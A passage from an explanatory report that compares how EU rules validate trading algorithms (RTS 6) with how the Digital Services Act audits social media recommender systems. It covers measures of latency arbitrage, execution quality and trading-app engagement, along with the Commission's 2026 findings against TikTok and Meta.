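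The case for self-testing is that a firm knows its own code far better than a regulator could, and most firms wouldn't want to hand their strategies to an outsider. The interview study proposes a compromise for firms that buy their software. Regulators would supervise the vendors directly, and the vendors would test algorithms on data pooled from all their clients. Firms that write their own algorithms, including many of the fastest traders, would still test them in-house.

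The tests can also be unrealistic. Many respondents to ESMA's consultation thought the stress tests produced artificial results. Doubling the volume of messages shows whether the firm's computers can cope, but not how the algorithm will affect the market. Firms in the FCA's review also ran their algorithms on data from past periods of stress, which is more informative. But if a firm only replays old prices, those prices won't respond to the algorithm's orders. In such a replay, the 2010 selling algorithm would have sold 9% of the recorded volume each minute, without the extra volume or fall in price that its selling could cause. To see those effects, the firm would need a simulated market in which other traders react.

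Comana and colleagues asked in 2019 whether annual notification is frequent enough for firms whose business changes constantly. RTS 6 does require tests and approval before each substantial update, so a compliant firm won't leave a major change unexamined for a year. The annual cycle is more of a problem with gradual drift, and with market changes that make an unaltered algorithm dangerous.

The reviews may also focus too much on procedure. A consultant in the interview study found the SEC more interested than the FCA in how algorithms might interact harmfully, and the study suggests that UK audits tend to check whether the right person has signed the right form. Many respondents to ESMA's consultation complained that firms had too little guidance on the annual self-assessment, so the results were uneven and of doubtful use to regulators. Yet they opposed a standard template because it might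 encourage box-ticking. They also didn't want ESMA to define "disorderly trading conditions", because markets differ too much. Without a definition, each firm largely decides what its algorithms have to avoid.

### An algorithm that passes every test

A firm could follow RTS 6 perfectly and still release an algorithm that makes other people worse off. One example is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an out-of-date price by reaching it before others can trade on it or cancel it, as the fast trader in the first section did. The algorithm works as its developers intended. Its orders are small, few and close to the market price, so they pass the pre-trade controls. Trading stays orderly, and the surveillance system has no manipulation to report because the algorithm doesn't mislead anyone. But the market maker loses money and may pass the cost on to ordinary investors.

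A senior trader in the interview study observed that pre-trade controls measure things like messages per second and price movements, which don't necessarily reveal what a strategy is meant to achieve. The better inventories do record this. But even when a firm records that an algorithm's objective is arbitrage, RTS 6 requires it to check only that the algorithm pursues that objective safely, not whether anyone else gains from it.

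RTS 6 gives other traders some protection. Firms must watch for manipulation, and their annual review must consider the risks that their strategies pose to "the fair and orderly functioning of the markets". A supervisor could read "fair" broadly enough to treat an algorithm that profits only by being faster as such a risk. But in practice the requirements deal with errors, capacity, disorder and forbidden conduct, and none requires a firm to estimate what its algorithm costs the people it trades with.

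There is a reasonable case for leaving an algorithm's cost to others out of validation. Whenever prices move after a trade, one side would have done better to wait, so regulators can't ban every algorithm that profits from somebody else's loss. Arbitrage can also help investors by keeping prices in line across exchanges. A single firm would struggle to work out its algorithm's overall effect because it sees only its own trades, and it has an obvious interest in the answer, so there are good reasons not to let it judge its own usefulness. But because validation doesn't measure the cost to others, a clean report is no evidence that this cost is small.

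## How the cost of trading algorithms to others is measured

Researchers and regulators can often measure what a firm's trading algorithm costs other people without relying on the firm's own review. They compare what someone paid with a market price and state the difference in money. Recommender feeds have no such benchmark. The table lists four problems, who loses from each, and a formula for measuring the loss, which in every case relies on a proxy.

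| Problem | Who loses | Formula | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor execution | The client whose order the algorithm handles | (average price paid − mid-price at the decision) ÷ mid-price at the decision | The mid-price at the decision, for a fair price |
| Latency arbitrage | Traders with out-of-date orders, and investors who pay wider spreads | Profits from races ÷ value of trading | The mid-price ten seconds later, for the true value |
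| Excessive or misleading orders | Exchanges and other traders | Orders sent ÷ trades made | Unfilled orders, for orders that nobody meant to fill |
| Apps that encourage trading | The app's users | Extra trades × loss per trade + earnings given up elsewhere | Money, for user welfare |

### Execution quality

Suppose a US pension fund decides to buy 10,000 shares when the mid-price is $50.00. Its broker's algorithm splits the order into small pieces and pays an average of $50.03 a share. The fund has spent $300 more than the shares were worth at the mid-price when it made the decision. On an order of $500,000, that is an execution shortfall of 6 basis points. (For a sale, the two prices in the brackets swap places.)

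Part of the shortfall would arise with almost any algorithm. If the spread is 2 cents, even a small order that buys at the best offer costs 1 cent a share, or 2 basis points. The other 4 basis points might come from the algorithm's own buying, which pushes the price up, or from unrelated news. Nobody can separate these causes for a single order. Over thousands of orders, though, unrelated price movements should largely cancel out. If one broker's shortfall is consistently higher than another's on similar orders, the cause is probably its algorithm or its choice of venues.

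The calculation also has to include shares the algorithm failed to buy. Suppose it bought 6,000 shares at $50.02 and gave up on the rest as the price rose to $50.20. The shortfall on the shares it bought is only 4 basis points, which looks better than before. But if the fund still wants the other 4,000, they will cost it an extra $800. Adding the $120 on the first 6,000 gives $920, or 18.4 basis points of the full order. A broker judged only on completed trades could improve its score by abandoning difficult orders.

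Brokers have a legal duty of best execution, which roughly means taking care to get clients the best result available. In the US, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, sets out the duty in detail. The SEC also requires two sets of public reports that help outsiders check brokers' performance.

Rule 605 requires exchanges and other firms that execute orders to publish monthly statistics on how well they executed them. In 2024 the SEC added several new statistics, including the effective spread as a percentage of the quoted spread, where a lower percentage means a better price for the investor. The quoted spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and the effective spread is twice the distance between the mid-price and the price of the trade. If the best bid is $10.00, the best offer is $10.02 and an investor buys at $10.015, the quoted spread is 2 cents and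 the effective spread is 1 cent, so the figure is 50%.

The amended rule also covers brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Grants Exemptions for Enhanced Stock Execution Reports*, so investors should be able to compare large brokers directly. The SEC's *Extension of Compliance Date for Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2025) moved the compliance date from 14 December 2025 to 1 August 2026. The SEC (2026) granted some exemptions in April but kept the August date.

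Rule 605 doesn't measure execution shortfall, because it measures each order only from the time the reporting firm receives it. Each small piece of the pension fund's order could fill at a better price than the current offer, even as the price climbed from $50.00 to $50.06. The fund would have to calculate the 6-basis-point shortfall itself.

Under Rule 606, brokers publish quarterly reports on where they send retail customers' orders and what they receive in return. The Wealth Advisor explains that, since an earlier set of amendments, these reports have covered share orders of any size that the broker must execute promptly. An investigator can use the Rule 606 reports to see where a broker's orders go, and the Rule 605 statistics to see how well orders are executed there.

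These reports matter because brokers can profit from sending orders to an exchange that is worse for the client. Many US exchanges pay a rebate on each waiting order that another trader fills, and fund it by charging that trader a fee. Suppose a client wants to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00, and the broker can place the order on either of two exchanges. Exchange A pays the broker 0.3 cents a share. Exchange B pays nothing but charges sellers less, so sellers go there first. The order therefore waits longer on A and may never fill. If it is 10 percentage points less likely to fill on A than on B, and the client pays 5 cents a share more when it doesn't fill, choosing A costs the client $5 on average and earns the broker up to $3.

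In *Can Brokers Have It All?* (2016), the economists Robert Battalio, Shane Corwin and Robert Jennings identified retail brokers that seemed to route orders to maximise such payments. These brokers sold orders for immediate execution to other trading firms. If an order could wait, they sent it to an exchange with large rebates. The economists then examined proprietary order records and a broad sample of trades, and found that waiting orders fared worse on several measures at venues with higher rebates and fees.

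That pattern is a good reason to investigate a broker, but it doesn't prove that clients lost overall. According to an objection in a Markets Media article, studies of execution prices leave out fees and rebates because the broker pays or receives them. A broker could use its rebates to lower its commissions, but even if the broker in the example passed the whole $3 on to the client, the client would still be $2 worse off.

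The SEC has tried to reduce this conflict of interest, with little effect so far. In 2024 it adopted a lower cap on the fees that fund the rebates, but has delayed it until November 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules*. It also proposed its own best-execution rule, then withdrew it in June 2025. For now, US investors depend mainly on FINRA's rule and on people who read the reports.

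### Latency arbitrage

The cost of latency arbitrage is harder to see, because ordinary market data record only the messages that changed the order book. If five firms race to buy at an out-of-date price, the data show one trade. They omit the four orders that arrived too late and the market maker's failed attempt to cancel.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used data that include the failures. The FCA exercised its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK shares, for 43 trading days in 2015. There were about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. The researchers counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

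- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tried to trade. The others could be trying either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The first two participants' messages arrived so close together that the second could not have been a response to the first.

For the last condition, they added the exchange's processing time for the first message to 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction they observed from any trader. The total was typically about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, each share would have had fewer than four such clusters a day.

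These races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82% of the races.

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by multiplying the number of shares by the difference between the price in the race and the mid-price ten seconds later. The average race was worth about half a tick a share, or roughly £2 in total. Traders don't know in advance how prices will move, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money when measured one second later.

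Race profits totalled about £132,000 a day. That is 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races, where the cost ends up if market makers widen their spreads. At the second rate, someone who trades £10,000 of shares outside a race pays about 53p, and a large investor who trades £1 billion pays £53,400.

### What would happen without races

Aquilina and colleagues then asked how much cheaper trading would be if the exchange ran frequent batch auctions. In this design, the exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and fills them together at a single price. Being a microsecond faster gives a trader almost no advantage, and a market maker has time to cancel an out-of-date offer.

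Their model balances what a market maker earns from the spread against what it loses to better-informed traders. Suppose that in an hour, six ordinary investors each trade one share, public news changes the share's value once, and traders with private information act twice. Each piece of information changes the value by 12p. The market maker earns half the spread, h, from each ordinary investor. It loses 12 − h each time someone trades on new information. If competition leaves it with no profit:

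with races: 6h = (1 + 2) × (12 − h), so h = 4p

without races: 6h = 2 × (12 − h), so h = 3p

Batch auctions protect the market maker from the race over public news but not from private information, so the spread falls by a quarter instead of disappearing. In real data, researchers can't observe the spread without races. But the model gives the same answer from two amounts that they can observe:

reduction = race profits ÷ half-spreads paid outside races = (12 − 4) ÷ (8 × 4) = 25%

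The 8 in the second bracket is the number of trades outside races, six by ordinary investors and two by traders with private information. In the London data, race profits were 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races, and investors paid a half-spread of just over 3 basis points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a reduction of 17%.

The 17% figure is less certain than the 0.53 basis points because it depends on how people would behave in a market the researchers didn't observe. It holds only if competition would force market makers to pass on everything they saved. If they kept half, investors' costs would fall by only about 8%. Some traders might also move to an exchange that still offered continuous trading.

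The estimate of race profits is uncertain because it comes from shares on one exchange in 2015 and depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race. When Aquilina and colleagues varied this window from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, their estimate for the world's stock markets ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year, with a central figure of $5 billion. With the longest window, races made up 44% of trading in FTSE 100 shares.

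Defenders of high-frequency trading can also point out that race profits don't measure its benefits. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets has made trading cheaper overall, and some of the firms that win races also act as market makers. The six fastest firms supplied 42% of the waiting orders filled in races. If their race profits paid for that service, removing those profits might widen spreads.

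However, races seem to make market making less attractive even for the fastest firms. Ten seconds after a firm's waiting order was filled, the firm was on average 1.8 basis points worse off if the trade was part of a race, and 0.2 better off if it wasn't. The six fastest firms lost 1.7 basis points in races, almost as much as the 1.9 that other firms lost. Fast firms may still earn more from the races they win than they lose in others, but they could earn those profits without ever offering a price to an ordinary investor. Four of the six took five times as much liquidity in races as they supplied.

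The cost of latency arbitrage is too small to affect how an ordinary household should save, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge, but it is real and adds up for large investors. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support either the lobbyist for high-frequency traders who called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth" or the writer Michael Lewis, who called the market "rigged".

### Order-to-trade ratios and manipulation alerts

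Exchanges and regulators also watch for harm with cruder measures that don't estimate it in money. One is the order-to-trade ratio, which is 100 for a firm that sends 1,000 orders and makes 10 trades. Exchanges track this ratio because large numbers of unfilled orders use up their capacity, and because manipulators often place orders they intend to cancel.

Charges based on such counts can be easy to avoid. In 2015 the London Stock Exchange charged 1p for an order that would expire immediately if it couldn't trade, but nothing for an ordinary order. Aquilina and colleagues point out that a trader could avoid the fee by sending an ordinary order and then cancelling it, which would have much the same effect but give the exchange two messages to process instead of one. Even so, over 90% of attempts to trade in races used the kind of order that carried the charge, perhaps because 1p is small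 compared with a £2 prize.

The exchange charged a higher fee, 5p a message, to traders whose ratio was 500 or higher. Suppose a firm has sent 50,000 orders and made 80 trades, a ratio of 625. If it makes another 25 trades of one share each, the ratio drops to 476, even though the firm has sent slightly more messages. EU rules make this tactic less useful by requiring exchanges to calculate the ratio by volume as well as by number. A one-share trade hardly changes the volume ratio. A firm could lower the volume ratio by making its cancelled orders smaller, but that wouldn't lower the ratio by number.

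A more serious problem is that the ratio can make a firm that profits from latency arbitrage look better behaved than one that loses money to it. A market maker has to replace its bids and offers whenever the price moves, so it may send hundreds of orders for each trade. It also cancels quickly to avoid losing money to latency arbitrage. A firm that sends orders only when it sees an out-of-date price, and succeeds one time in ten, has a ratio of just 10.

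Manipulation alerts have similar weaknesses. Suppose a surveillance system raises an alert when a trader buys shares and, within one second, cancels a large order to sell. A manipulator who knows the rule can wait two seconds. Most alerts are also false alarms. If 100 in a million order patterns are manipulative, and the system catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 alerts, of which 90 are real. A manager at the firm that runs the system can make its figures look better by raising the threshold for an alert, and may not notice that the system now misses more manipulation.

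To find the cost of a proven case, an investigator has to estimate what the price would have been without the misleading orders. If false orders to buy raised a share's price from £10.00 to £10.03, and other people bought 20,000 shares at the higher price, those buyers overpaid by £600 in total. The ratio and the alerts can help the investigator decide where to look, but a fall in either doesn't show that harm has fallen.

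### Trading apps that encourage engagement

Some trading apps use the same methods as social media to hold attention, and this engagement can lead directly to fees and losses. In *Digital engagement practices*, an experiment for the FCA, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) tested four such features on 9,140 people in the UK.

Each participant received 50p of real money to invest in nine made-up shares and funds, and had five minutes to trade. Prices moved unpredictably around a rising trend, and every trade after the first allocation carried a 2% fee, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and stop trading. Participants could spend their time on a typing task instead, which paid 1p for each short code they copied correctly. A control group used a plain version of the app, and each of the other groups used a version with one added feature.

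People in the control group made 13.6 trades on average. Those who got a notification every 15 seconds, such as a message that a company "had recent gains", made 11% more. Those who earned points towards a £10 prize draw by trading made 12% more, although the draw was worth about 0.1p to each person. Flashing prices and a leaderboard of successful traders didn't significantly change the number of trades.

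None of the features significantly reduced investment returns, but the experiment was too small to detect the likely effect. Each extra trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so the prize draw, which added 1.6 trades, should have lowered returns by about 0.16 points. Individual returns had a standard deviation of 28.6 points, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for well-being surveys, detecting a 0.16-point difference would take about half a million people per group, and this experiment had about 1,800.

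The loss was clearer in the typing task. All four features drew people away from it, and they completed between 8% and 25% fewer codes than the control group, which cost them between 1.1p and 3.8p each. By comparison, 0.16% of a 50p stake is 0.08p. The largest measurable cost therefore came from the time people could have spent on something else. The value of that time is W in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. It is very hard to observe on a social media feed, but here the researchers set it at 1p a code.

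Trading for five minutes with 50p at stake is very different from real investing, so a later FCA study, *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), used real trading records. It sorted UK trading apps by their number of engagement features and followed their users for seven months. The median user of the apps with the most features made seven times as many trades as the median user of those with the fewest. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and how long the account had been open, losses of more than 2% of income were 4.8 percentage points more common on the apps with the most features.

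This doesn't show that the features caused the losses. Only the apps with the most features offered cryptocurrencies and contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, often made with borrowed money. When the researchers also adjusted for who used these products, the gap in large losses shrank from 4.8 points to 0.8. Users of apps with a medium number of features had fewer large losses than users of apps with the fewest. If each added feature did more damage, one would expect them to have more, though they also had smaller portfolios.

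However, the 0.8-point estimate could be too low. If notifications tempt people into risky products, the resulting losses are part of the harm, but adjusting for those products removes these losses from the estimate. The records can't show how often this happens. In a review of trading apps, the FCA also found that some firms didn't adequately check whether customers understood high-risk investments, so better checks might prevent some losses even if firms kept sending the notifications.

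In the United States, the SEC (2023) proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to determine whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investors'. If it did, they would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effects. A broker that earned money from every trade and chose its notifications by how many trades they produced would probably have had to stop choosing them that way, or show that it had removed the harm to investors.

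SEC commissioners approved the proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), by three votes to two along party lines, according to the ICI, a trade body for investment funds. The law firm Sidley argued in *SEC Proposes Sweeping New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* that it covered much more than most people would consider predictive analytics. That objection to the scope is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the concern about an app that profits when its users trade too much. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

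Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required UK firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the FCA expects them not to design features that exploit customers' behavioural biases. Firms must also test their products appropriately. A firm with a trading app could test it by repeating the FCA's experiment on its own customers, with a control group that gets no notifications, and comparing fees and returns after a year instead of five minutes.

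## How recommender systems are audited under current law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest equivalent to RTS 6 for social media feeds. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Like RTS 6, the DSA relies heavily on companies to examine themselves.

### The DSA's yearly cycle

The cycle starts with a risk assessment. Under Article 34, a platform must look for "systemic risks" that arise from its design or use, including the design of its recommender system. One of these risks is "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". The Act doesn't specify how serious the consequences must be, how to measure well-being, or how to separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else on the platform. The platform must repeat the assessment every year and before it releases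 anything likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The Act lists options, such as testing and adapting the recommender system, but leaves the choice to the platform.

Once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the platform has met these and its other duties under the Act. The company chooses and pays the auditor. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to report what it has done about them or explain why it won't make them. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

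Article 27 also requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including why some count for more than others. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. This version is often a reverse-chronological feed. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram switched people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. An auditor would have missed this problem by checking only that the option existed.

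Finally, Article 40 lets regulators demand the data they need to check compliance and require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that the Commission adopted in 2025. They can also ask for public data, but according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2025), the Commission preliminarily found that burdensome procedures at Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may leave researchers with partial or unreliable data.

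### What an auditor checks

The accountancy firm BDO audited X for the period from August 2024 to June 2025. Its report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers 75 requirements. BDO's conclusion was "positive" or "positive with comments" on 51 of them, including the requirements to explain the recommender's parameters and to offer a feed without profiling. A platform can meet both of these requirements regardless of how its ranking affects users.

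For 14 more duties, nothing had happened during the audit period that required X to use its procedures, so BDO checked only their design. These included the Article 40 duties to give regulators data and explain algorithms on request. No regulator had made such a request to X, though the Commission has separate powers to demand information when it investigates a platform.

BDO reached no conclusion on the other ten because the Commission was already investigating X over them. Those ten included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, the only part of the audit that would have dealt with harm from the feed. The audit therefore applied no standard of harm to X's recommender. Where BDO reached conclusions, X was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing any benchmarks needed to apply them.

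BDO explained that it couldn't obtain enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's investigation. Yet X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had reached negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 while the Commission was investigating them (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). X then changed auditors. That doesn't prove X was looking for a more lenient one, but a company that can replace a critical auditor can easily put pressure on the next.

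The overall grade in an audit report is also nearly useless for comparing platforms, because a single negative conclusion on any requirement makes the overall opinion negative. In the second year of audits, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion (the adult site Stripchat) and one "positive with comments" (Snapchat), according to KPMG (2026), which is itself a DSA auditor. But KPMG also found that only 6% of the conclusions on individual requirements were negative, down from 11% the year before. Google (2025) objected that a negative opinion might reflect only how a company documents its compliance, or a problem it has already fixed. That is a fair complaint, but the one requirement a platform fails out of 75 could also be the duty to reduce harm.

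### Three preliminary findings on feeds

The Commission has examined harm from feeds more directly than the auditors have. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings about the design of feeds. A preliminary finding is an allegation, and the company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing before the Commission decides.

The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) explains that these features reward users with new content and put the brain into "autopilot mode", which resembles the impulsive system 1 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. It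 thought TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also thought users could too easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools.

The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok promised to challenge the Commission's findings by every available means, and called them "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

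On 10 July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists the same four features and kinds of evidence, and adds that Meta hadn't considered how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

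Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day (Taha, 2026, *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'*). This answers only part of the case, because the findings also cover adults and the Commission had already objected that parental controls work only if parents have the time and skill to use them.

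The third set of findings, on 6 November, dealt with the ranking itself. The Commission argued that TikTok's For You feed leads people into "rabbit holes", in which watching a few videos about sadness or weight loss brings many more. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data, and examined roughly 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design specialists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their concern was repetition. Officials found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

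The Commission says TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly (Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they saw.

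Removing viewing time from TikTok's ranking would be a much bigger change than adding a break reminder. TikTok would no longer treat a user's inability to look away as a request for more. But the feed might then rely more on likes, comments and shares, which could favour provocative videos, as YouTube's ranking by clicks once favoured lurid thumbnails. The outcome would depend on whether TikTok could replace viewing time with preferences that users state explicitly, and on most platforms few people use the controls for doing so.

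None of the three press releases reports an experiment showing how much worse off the ranking makes users. The Commission can establish a breach without one, since platforms' duties are to assess risks properly and take effective measures against them. Measuring the harm would still require an experiment, and Martin reports that officials are keeping their specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

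Martin also describes a disturbing control group at TikTok. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company left about 10% of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the feed showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. A platform has to withhold a safety feature from some users to find out whether it works, but the test should be small and short, with a rule for stopping early, particularly when minors are involved.

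### What is final, and what may not survive in court

By mid-November 2026, none of these three cases had led to a final decision. If the breaches are confirmed, each case could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion. The first two fines under the DSA were far smaller, at €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026 (Hajdari, in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*). X's fine concerned its blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not how it ranks posts.

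X waited about 17 months between preliminary findings and a decision. At that pace, TikTok would get its two decisions in July 2027 and April 2028, and Meta would get its decision in December 2027, with appeals to follow.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the addictive-design findings may fail in court. The DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so Meta can argue that it could not have known it had to turn them off. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors. The essay also points out that in a 2025 judgment on Amazon, the EU's General Court declined to adopt the quantifiable criteria that financial regulators use for systemic risk.

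This objection is strongest against the demand to turn off particular features. It is weaker against the November findings, because the Act names recommender systems both as a source of risk and as something a platform may have to adapt. Even so, TikTok could not have learned from the Act in advance how many similar videos in a row are too many. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would be more specific. It would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

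### The UK and the United States

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 focuses more on types of content than on engagement. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from harmful content, and the regulator, Ofcom, has published codes on how to do so. Where the risk is high enough, a platform should keep material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and give less prominence to other harmful content, such as violent videos. Another code is closer to the rules for trading algorithms. Under it, a platform that already tests ranking changes on live users and carries certain risks should check whether each change would expose people to more illegal content. Platforms must also reassess their risks before any significant change to their design. The Act doesn't require a yearly independent audit, though Ofcom can order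 a report from an outside expert.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, so most of the activity is in the states and the courts. A 2024 California law requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving personalised feeds to users they know are minors, and New York passed a similar law the same year. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that California's law violated the right to free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law, including the limits on feeds, but blocked a rule about hiding like counts from minors. The Supreme Court has not decided whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected, but expressly left aside feeds of that kind. In June 2026, a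 court refused to dismiss claims by 29 state attorneys general that Meta's platforms are addictive to children, as Taha notes. That ruling lets the claims proceed but doesn't decide whether they are true.

### The DSA and RTS 6, duty by duty

The table compares what EU law requires of a firm with a trading algorithm and of a very large platform with a recommender system.

| Duty | Trading algorithm (RTS 6) | Recommender system (DSA) | Status for recommenders |
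|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and stated purpose | Firms must trace each order to an algorithm, trader or client; many keep a full inventory with purposes | Platforms must publish the main ranking parameters, but not their launch metrics or a list of models | Partly required |
| Testing before release | Required, on systems separate from live trading | Risk assessment before a change with a likely critical impact; testing is one possible way to reduce risk | Partly required |
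| Definition of a material change | Material changes need review, but firms largely decide what counts | "Critical impact" has no numerical threshold | Required, but vague |
| Staged release | Required, with limits set in advance | Platforms run A/B tests for their own purposes | Voluntary |
| Stop function | Required: firms must be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once | Platforms can undo a change; the Commission can order urgent interim measures | Voluntary |
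| Annual validation | Required, by the firm's own staff | Required: the platform's risk assessment and an outside audit | Required |
| Supervisor's data | Detailed order records; high-frequency firms keep theirs for five years | Data and explanations on request; risk-assessment documents kept for three years | Required, but with no standard log of what users saw |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is stricter than the rules on algorithmic trading in one important respect, because it requires an outside audit every year. It also requires platforms to assess harm to other people, whereas a trading firm can validate its algorithm without estimating the harm to anyone else.

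The biggest gap is in what the law requires before release. Platforms already run the A/B tests that a staged release would need, and they could add a measure of regret and a limit at which the test must stop, but the DSA requires neither. Its "critical impact" threshold is also badly suited to products that change constantly, because small changes can add up without any one of them looking critical. ESMA raised the same problem about trading algorithms.

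The lack of a log also limits audits of recommender systems. A financial regulator can reconstruct what a trading algorithm did on a particular afternoon. To do the same for a feed, an investigator would need to know which posts the system considered, what it predicted about them and which version of the ranking formula it used. Keeping these records for every user would be expensive and intrusive, but a random sample of feeds, with names removed, would be enough for most purposes.

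### Auditing the procedure or the outcome

A platform might identify late-night use as a risk and remind users at 11 pm to take a break. An auditor could confirm that the company wrote the policy, that the reminder works and that every account receives it. If 95% of users dismiss the reminder and the other 5% stop 20 minutes earlier than they would have, it reduces use by an average of one minute per user a night. The measure would pass an audit of procedure, but an auditor assessing outcomes would have to decide whether that reduction is enough.

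The DSA requires effective measures, so its audits should in principle address that question, but auditors lack an agreed standard to apply. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the first round of reports used compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) calls for binding design standards and for companies to have to prove, with specific evidence, that they meet them.

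Checking procedure has some value. The addictive-design findings against TikTok and Meta both drew on the companies' own risk assessments, which might not exist if the law hadn't required them. Outcomes are also hard to audit when a ranking change may move well-being by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. But a clean audit of procedure is not evidence that a feed is harmless.

One proposal would test what the feed contains instead of how the company manages it. Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah set out the method in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021), and developed it with Aleksander Madry in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023). The auditor takes the feed a platform would show a user and compares it with a baseline feed, such as the posts that user would see in chronological order. The platform passes if the two are similar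 enough that even a very impressionable reader would draw much the same conclusions from either.

A simplified version with one kind of content shows how the test works. Say 10% of the posts in the baseline feed are about dieting, and the auditor collects n posts from each feed. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of failing a feed that is really the same as the baseline, the platform fails when the difference between the two shares is more than about

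1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n)

With 100 posts from each feed, the limit is 8.3 percentage points, so the platform would fail if more than about 18% of its posts were about dieting. With 1,000 posts from each, it would fail above about 13%. With a large enough sample, a platform would fail over a trivial difference, so the regulator has to choose the sample size carefully.

The auditor needs to see only what the algorithm produces, not its code or users' private data. The regulator also doesn't have to decide which posts are acceptable, which would be especially difficult in the United States. Cen and colleagues also find that a platform can meet the requirement without losing much engagement if it has a wide enough variety of content to choose from.

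An auditor could use the method to measure the rabbit-hole effect by comparing the feeds of two accounts that are identical except that the user of one has lingered on diet videos, and reporting how much the feeds differ after an hour. A regulator would still have to decide how large a difference to allow, but TikTok would know the limit in advance.

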